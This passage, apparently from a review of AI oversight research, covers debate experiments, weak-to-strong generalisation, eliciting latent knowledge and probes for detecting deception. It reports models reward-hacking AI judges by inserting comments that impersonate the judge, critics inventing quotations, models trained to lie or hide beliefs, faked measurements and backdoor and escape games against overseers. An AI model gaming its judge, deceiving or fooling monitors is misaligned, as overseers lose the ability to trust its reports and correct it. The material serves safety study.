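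Results for model judges were less consistent. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model acted as critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct.

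In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with using the solver alone. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.) Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is useful in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and with a critic present the judge checked the solution less often and relied on the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to separate this explanation from general differences in ability, but the results suggest a test that a developer could run before relying on an AI reviewer for Agent N's report.

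Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. So a full debate may be unnecessary for finished answers to checkable problems.

### Training against a judge

Most of these experiments used models without further training, but scalable oversight is supposed to supply a training signal. Training gives a model many chances to discover what its judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this on mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using RLAIF, the variant of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite.

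In the baseline, a model playing Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of solutions contained these comments. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique before the judge ruled and was rewarded when Alice lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

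That stability matters more than the peak, which rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when a model has stopped improving and started to fool the judge, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate needed help to achieve this. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and made false accusations, although letting Alice reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. These experiments all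 used problems with definite answers. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, it may be much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one.

### What happens as the gap widens

An overseer that copes with a slightly stronger system may fail against a much stronger one. To estimate how fast success falls, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

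p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with general ability, measured by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model can play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once there is nothing left to learn. The slope can differ between the two roles. In a game where one model hides a backdoor in a program and another inspects the code, general ability helped Houdinis more than Guards, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, stronger judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat as general ability rose.

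If Agent N assesses Agent N+1, which then assesses Agent N+2, each assessment is one of these games, and all of them have to succeed. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in a single step would succeed 76% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 91% of the time, and both would succeed 83% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four would succeed 80% of the time.

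Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the chance of success against a system 400 points stronger, assuming the best number of steps. It was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. For debate it was 51.7%, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, and debate levels off near 50%.

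These percentages are extrapolations from simple games in which researchers told the models to deceive, and they assume that a mistake in one step doesn't affect the next, so they are poor predictions for real systems. The more useful result is that a series of assessments can fail even when each step looks fairly safe. How quickly it fails depends on whether general ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

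### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach leaves the judge as weak as before and relies on the strong model to make sensible use of flawed labels. Burns and colleagues introduced this idea, weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers, which makes it the teacher. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tune the same large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

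PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues apply the same formula to their training experiment, but replace the teacher with a model trained without a critic. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between that model and one trained on correct answers.

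A student can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task, and even faulty labels are enough to indicate which task to do. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under idealised conditions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least as much as the student's answers differ from the teacher's labels. If the student copies every label, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

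The gains vary widely. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent a week refining four existing methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23, which AI agents then raised to 0.97. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that its method helped much less when a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion-parameter one than when the two were the same size. This is discouraging if the eventual gap in ability is between people and a superhuman system.

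PGR is also unreliable when the teacher's and ceiling model's scores are close. In one test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the teacher solved 11.4% of 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling model 19.6%, a difference of 41 problems. Each extra problem the student solves therefore adds more than two percentage points to PGR.

A more serious objection is that a small model's errors may not resemble human errors. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that a student learns its teacher's mistakes when it can express them in terms of its own main internal representations. A small model may make mistakes that a larger one can't easily express this way and so doesn't learn. Human misconceptions are easier for a large model to express because they are common in its training text. If physicists who believed in the aether labelled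 the data, a strong student could match their labels best by predicting their beliefs. A high PGR with a small model as teacher may therefore overstate what human labels could achieve.

### What a handicapped judge can stand for

The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that people cannot easily verify an oversight method on the tasks that need one, because those are the tasks they struggle to evaluate. Experiments with an answer key avoid this difficulty, so they reveal little about it. A judge who hasn't read a short story could read it in half an hour, but a reviewer of superhuman research might lack the concepts needed to understand the evidence and might not know which quotation or experiment to ask for.

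The debaters in these tests were also limited. Most of the models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest debater may have winning strategies that their human debaters did not find. Obfuscated arguments are one known possibility, but they are hard to fit into a short exchange about a story. High accuracy against today's debaters therefore does not guarantee any level of accuracy against stronger ones. Failures are also hard to interpret. Debate between copies of GPT-4 did not help judges in 2023, but debate between better-prompted models did help them a few months later.

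### Whether true answers would be enough

In his talk, Michael rejects the claim that debate would solve alignment if it led judges to the truth on every question. Some people argue that it would, because one could then ask the model what the right thing to do is and have it do that. But what people ask for often differs from what they want, and an overseer who sees only the request cannot reward a model for meeting the unstated part. Michael calls this the specification gap.

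Letting users judge the results would not close this gap. Users value different things, so a debater would have to know a user's values to know which arguments matter. People are also often mistaken about what they want, and a model could manipulate them into wanting something else. The ideal judge would be the user after careful reflection, but that person isn't available to give feedback. Michael suggests experiments in which an AI helps people work out what they want and revise their instructions, then asks whether they consider the new version better. He concedes that people could be manipulated into saying yes.

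Honest answers would still be very useful. A company assessing Agent N+1 doesn't need a theory of human values to ask whether Agent N repeated an experiment until it got the desired result, or left a failed test out of the report. A truthful answer about the failed test would let the company stop a deployment. Michael and colleagues (2023) expected debate to be "an important component in a supervision pipeline" even if it could not guarantee truthfulness. But truthful answers would not settle what the company should want from Agent N+1, and a model that answers truthfully when asked may still act on other aims when nobody asks.

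## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Debate and the other methods described so far reward a model for answers that a judge accepts. If the model knows something that no judge can check, even with an assistant or an opposing debater, this training can't reward it for reporting it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried to isolate this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. Knowledge is "latent" here if it affects what a model does but does not appear in the model's output.

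### The vault and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many devices too complicated for a person to operate. Developers train a network, the predictor, on camera footage. Given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search program looks for actions whose predicted video that model would rate highly.

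Some of the plans that score well may be terrible. If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks just as reassuring as it would if the vault had stopped a thief. People can't tell the good plans from the bad ones by reading the actions, which are too complicated to follow. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect a more capable system to find ways around those too. They also think something has gone wrong if the owner needs more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own controller.

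The predictor must in some sense represent internally that the picture would block the lens, because otherwise it could not have predicted the footage. So the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

Training the reporter requires questions that people can answer correctly. The developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious. They would train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it also answers honestly about plans nobody can follow.

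### Two reporters with the same score

Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports that information in words. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

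The table compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it, then covers the lens with a photograph | The theft, then the photograph | No | No | No |
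| A thief fakes the camera feed, then takes it | The diamond | None, because nobody can tell | No | Yes |
| The same, but a fooled labeller answers anyway | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

In the first three cases both reporters match the label, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They would give different answers in the fourth case, but it has no label. In the fifth, the label is wrong and training favours the simulator. Removing every labelling mistake would therefore take away a reason for training to produce the simulator, without adding a reason for it to produce the translator.

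Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. This is a little misleading, because training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and nobody knows which reporter they would favour. The same uncertainty applies to a reporter attached to Agent N. If it were trained on experiments that reviewers understand, it might learn to say either whether an experiment is worthless or whether a reviewer would think so.

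### Looking for a world where the method fails

Christiano had described his way of working on such problems in the essay *My research methodology*. His method resembles a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which that strategy produces a bad reporter. The breaker only has to show that this world is plausible, not that it is likely. The builder can then point out a contradiction in the breaker's description or propose a new strategy.

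A counterexample counts only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question that people understand, even though the predictor's latent knowledge clearly includes the right answer. The strategy must also be competitive, meaning that it takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone.

In most of their test worlds, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with a probability for each dependence. Real neural networks are much messier, but they argue that a method that fails in this simpler case probably won't work in real networks either.

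### Better labels

The builder might look for cases that would fool an observer but where someone else knows the truth. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive the people watching, and then labels the results. Say the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer answers wrongly and training penalises it.

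The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets every training question right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

AI assistants might be able to teach people that physics, but discovering it in a form people can follow could take far more computation than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they discover. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network to improve its predictions, whether or not anyone can explain the adjustments. The assistants have to learn through something like faster science, using hypotheses and experiments that people can understand.

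The report uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might cost much more to train. If so, the assistants people could afford would leave them knowing less than the predictor, and the reporter could learn to simulate people who have the assistants' help. Barnes and Christiano saw a similar limit in debate, which could not verify case by case what a model had learned from patterns in its data.

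A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, skips the scientific process and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best. The breaker answers that the best picture might not include the concept of a diamond.

### When concepts do not match

Suppose we had the complete code of a simulation of our universe. We could run it to get perfect predictions, but we would still have to find out which of its numbers correspond to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to represent the world. They hope people would recognise the right correspondence if they saw it, but they have no general procedure for checking one.

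The easiest mismatch to picture is between a predictor that represents atoms and people who think about solid objects. The report treats this as a useful but unlikely example. The main risk it describes is a network whose internal variables have no short description and are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human concepts. Some researchers hope to use natural latents, a mathematical account of concepts that different learners should share, to show when such a mismatch can't happen.

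Ordinary questions remain meaningful despite a mismatch. Suppose someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago, and the predictor represents only constantly changing physical fields. The answer should still be yes if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, and no if someone has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy.

The report deals only with questions like this one, where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. It sets aside questions based on a confused theory, such as whether miasma (bad air) caused an outbreak of flu. Christiano and colleagues think clear questions may be enough for safety, because if things are going well, whether people are alive and healthy should not be a borderline question. For Agent N, "Did you leave out a failed test?" is also a clear question, but "Is Agent N+1 scheming?" is less clear because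 researchers still argue about what counts as having an objective.

### Penalties on the bad reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, the developers could look at how the reporters work. Training would then minimise

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. When both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the one with the lower penalty wins.

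A penalty on complexity seems promising but can fail when the predictor is large. It is meant to favor the translator, which needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary can grow without limit as the predictor gets larger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The report gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The people in the example can't see the cells and know only objects that drift or flicker. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so an object made of a million cells needs an entry that covers all of them, while the people's rule that "this kind of object moves diagonally" stays the same length.

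Penalising computation works better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work in computing what happened, whereas the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from scratch. To defeat this penalty, the breaker needs a world in which the training questions are so easy that simulating a person's reasoning about them takes little computation, and the predictor is so large that even looking up an answer in it takes a lot. The report leaves open whether a clever choice of hard training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

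The builder might also penalise reporters that use late results of the predictor's computation. The predictor should compute that a theft takes place before it computes what the camera will show, and only the simulator needs the footage. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. The predictor can therefore compute what people will believe before it computes the truth, in which case the penalty favours the simulator.

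Consistency checks compare answers across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical and both tamper with the camera, but only one leaves a visible trace. A simulator reports tampering in one case and not in the other, which looks suspicious. The breaker imagines a reporter that also predicts the checks and gives whichever set of answers will pass them. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive, because there could be so many possible comparisons that honest answers take less computation than a consistent set of false ones. They were most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The centre later pursued this idea through heuristic arguments, which are formal explanations of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof.

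### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the builder's role and propose training strategies. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy submitted by mid-February. According to *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

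A proposal won if it dealt with every counterexample the centre had listed. The centre then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, so winning a prize did not mean solving the problem. The centre had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how many entrants had arrived at the same ideas.

The largest group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter if its answers helped another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The simulator's answers leave out whatever people can't see, so they should help less. But a dishonest reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. A reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

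Another winner, Sam Marks, used the fact that a simulator can change its answer abruptly. Suppose thieves put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second in the first theft, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until the movement is too fast for the camera to catch. The simulator answers that the diamond is gone as long as the camera catches the movement, then switches to answering that it is safe. The translator's answer stays the same throughout, so a penalty on sudden changes would favour the translator. However, the penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the natural one is the distance between the predictor's internal states. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" can describe a very different situation while barely changing the predictor's state.

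### A formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gave the first exact definition of the problem, using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also contains an agent's decisions and its utility, here the reward it receives in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees the variable before deciding. A variable that the developers can't see is latent for them, and the reward can't depend on it directly.

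Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real world and another for the agent's beliefs about it, which lets them separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the agent's best guess. Suppose the agent has observed o and someone asks for the value of Y. The answer y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where P is the probability according to the agent's own beliefs. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman and repeats one of his rare mistakes is honest but not truthful.

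This definition requires a single answer, not a probability. If Agent N believed there was a 45% chance that Agent N+1 was scheming, its honest answer to "Is Agent N+1 scheming?" would be no. Relying on that answer would be dangerous, so the safety assessments in Bowkis and colleagues' plan have to report a probability.

The paper proves three main results:

- If an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to settle a question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.
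- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. It gives the answers that the evaluator expects.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The third result, the impossibility in the title, is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that training may produce a simulator but not how likely this is, and it applies only if nothing in the training method favours the honest agent. It may not apply to methods that penalise a reporter's internal workings or give feedback based on its activations. The theorem formalises the argument that the 2021 report made informally.

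The second result is more troubling in practice, because people's mistakes on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise are systematic and therefore predictable. But it assumes an agent that gets the highest possible reward, and a real training process might tolerate a few errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and rechecking the few labels that affect the reporter unusually strongly. If training already favoured the translator and needed only 10,000 examples to find it, an error rate well below one in 10,000 might do no harm.

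Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which removes the problem of mismatched concepts. Their first two results further assume that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. Agent N's answers would not meet this condition, since they help decide which model the company deploys.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

A strategy that fails in an imaginary world might work on every network that people ever train. The centre acknowledged this when it announced the prize, writing that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". In *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that many people told him the task was impossible because any training method must fail under some conditions. He thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that he could not break on paper. He argued that researchers in theoretical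 computer science usually either solve a problem or find a clear explanation of why it has no solution, and that a simple case in which misalignment looked unavoidable would be worth knowing about.

Others objected that no real network simulates physics atom by atom or reasons from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed but expected powerful networks to do some things like this, among many others. He also knew of no alignment method that worked because a network was messy. He defended starting with theory by pointing out that a researcher can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to code one. He still wanted experiments to run in parallel, because he thought there was perhaps an even chance that theory would produce no major insight.

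Progress since then has been disappointing. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to be much closer to solving the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand what makes it so difficult. Nearly five years later Friedl and colleagues stated the difficulty more exactly but offered no solution.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons other researchers give for not needing a worst-case solution. The first is that training on easy questions may turn out to produce honest answers to hard ones. The second is that developers may be able to stop at weaker systems, whose work people can oversee with debate and similar methods, and have those systems solve alignment. This is essentially the plan to automate alignment research, and it lowers the standard considerably, because a reporter would have to work only on Agent N, not on every conceivable network. Christiano and colleagues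 reply that a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after AI becomes superhuman, possibly with little warning. A company that relied on such a method would have to show at every step from Agent N to Agent N+1 that it still worked. The company can use a counterexample to decide which failure to test for, but the decision to deploy also depends on how likely that failure is in its model, which the builder–breaker game doesn't estimate.

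Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and different sources of labels, and treat a plan as suspect if even one of them reported tampering. (Probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations, are very simple reporters.) A reporter that raises an alarm when a person would have seen nothing wrong is probably not simulating a person. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. They thought the approach might plausibly work against mismatched concepts but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to run their own planning or learning internally.

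## Probes that try to read what a model knows

The reporters in the ELK problem are imaginary, but researchers can build very simple ones. A linear probe takes the activation at one layer, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If a is the activation and w the list of weights, the probe's output is

p = σ(w · a + b),

where b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit the weights, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The model itself doesn't change. They then test the probe on new statements.

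A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, and that a weighted sum can extract it. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or takes it to be true. If the model answered every training question correctly, a probe that reads the truth would get the same score as one that reads what the model is about to say. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, would also get that score.

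### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and a probe gives each one a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. (They first subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.) Training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

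[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence and is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. A pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both interpretations and kept the better result.

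Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. In a smaller test, closer to the ELK problem, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the right answers were still in the activations.

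*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can be written as h, which is 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. The proof doesn't establish whether a linear probe can express such a property or whether training would find it.

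Farquhar and colleagues found that training sometimes produces probes that detect something other than what the model knows. They added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, each prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. The researchers note that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

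Even so, the Alice result looks like a small version of the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods after CCS to have the same problem, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what many kinds of people believe, and those beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a label-free method that did no better than guessing when the target concept was not prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of label-free methods and probes trained on easy labelled examples. When a prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.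 On comments by politicians and others, nearly all the methods sorted statements by political leaning even when prompted to judge factual correctness. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels for comparison.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To test whether a probe can read knowledge that a model doesn't express, researchers need a model whose answers contradict its knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 such models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

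In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. This imitates an overseer who can check simple, honest answers but needs the truth about difficult, dishonest ones. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The best probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe fitted to Bob's answers and 0.87 for one fitted to correct answers, for a PGR of 75%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, PGR was 89%. CCS recovered 54% in the demanding test but only 15% when trained on all the examples, although it was meant to benefit from being able to use unlabelled examples.

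Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer whatever the model's output, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which probes fitted only where a model answered truthfully had an AUROC near zero where it deceived, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts ranked every pair correctly, even for a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. But a developer can only assemble such a mixture after finding out when the model deceives.

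These experiments meet only part of the ELK standard. Mallen and colleagues knew all the answers and had trained the models to give them under Alice's name. Alice's answers were also the ones a well-informed person would give, so a probe that detected what people believe would have passed. The results show that a probe can separate what a model knows from what it outputs, which is easier than separating what it knows from what people believe.

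### Faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the harder problem. One of its four datasets turns the diamond puzzle into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, then a protector and a robber run code that may change the contents. Three checks then measure the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault and test whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond disappears but all three checks still come out positive.

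Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector that distinguishes real successes from faked ones. They had correct labels only for simple programs without tampering. A human simulator that relies on the checks fails this test because it would classify both as real.

On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the ground truth. On stories about an AI told to earn a large profit, the best method was far from perfect. Some methods that had learned from the simple cases did worse than chance on these harder ones, ranking faked successes above real ones. On programs that passed their tests but might still be wrong, no method made much progress.

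Roger and colleagues could score the detectors only because they had written the tampering themselves or, for the stories, had treated GPT-4's labels as correct. A careful programmer could spot the tampering by reading the code, so a detector that only imitated such a programmer would pass the diamond test too.

### Detecting lies in current models

Much recent work trains probes to detect deception instead of truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers instruct the model to play either an honest or a deceptive person, then follow both instructions with the same words, such as "The blue whale is the...". Since the words are identical, the probe has to learn what the instruction changed in the activations. The paper concludes that such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. A reviewer could use one to detect that Agent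 N may be lying about its key experiment, but not that the experiment is worthless, and the probe would miss an honest mistake.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that probes built from generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about doing something dangerous, could tell when a model deliberately trained to misbehave was about to do so. It left open whether this would work for deception that arose naturally. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported probes that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

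Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Three of the detectors did much worse on 13 model organisms that had learned to lie in training. One organism had learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The three detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies from the models used to build the organisms, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the organisms themselves. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.) The fourth detector, a model that read the organisms' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on them, partly because Cooney and colleagues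 had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes something else, which already requires a kind of lie detector. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models in seven earlier collections believed the truths they supposedly lied about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, had already argued that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

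*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many falsified transcripts. Its probe for falsified claims in transcripts of a Gemini model reached an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processing Gemini's transcripts, so the score reflects what a reader could recognise in the transcripts and doesn't directly measure what Gemini knew.

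Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. A company would need that kind of claim to rule out scheming in Agent N+1.

### Asking the model or reading its activations

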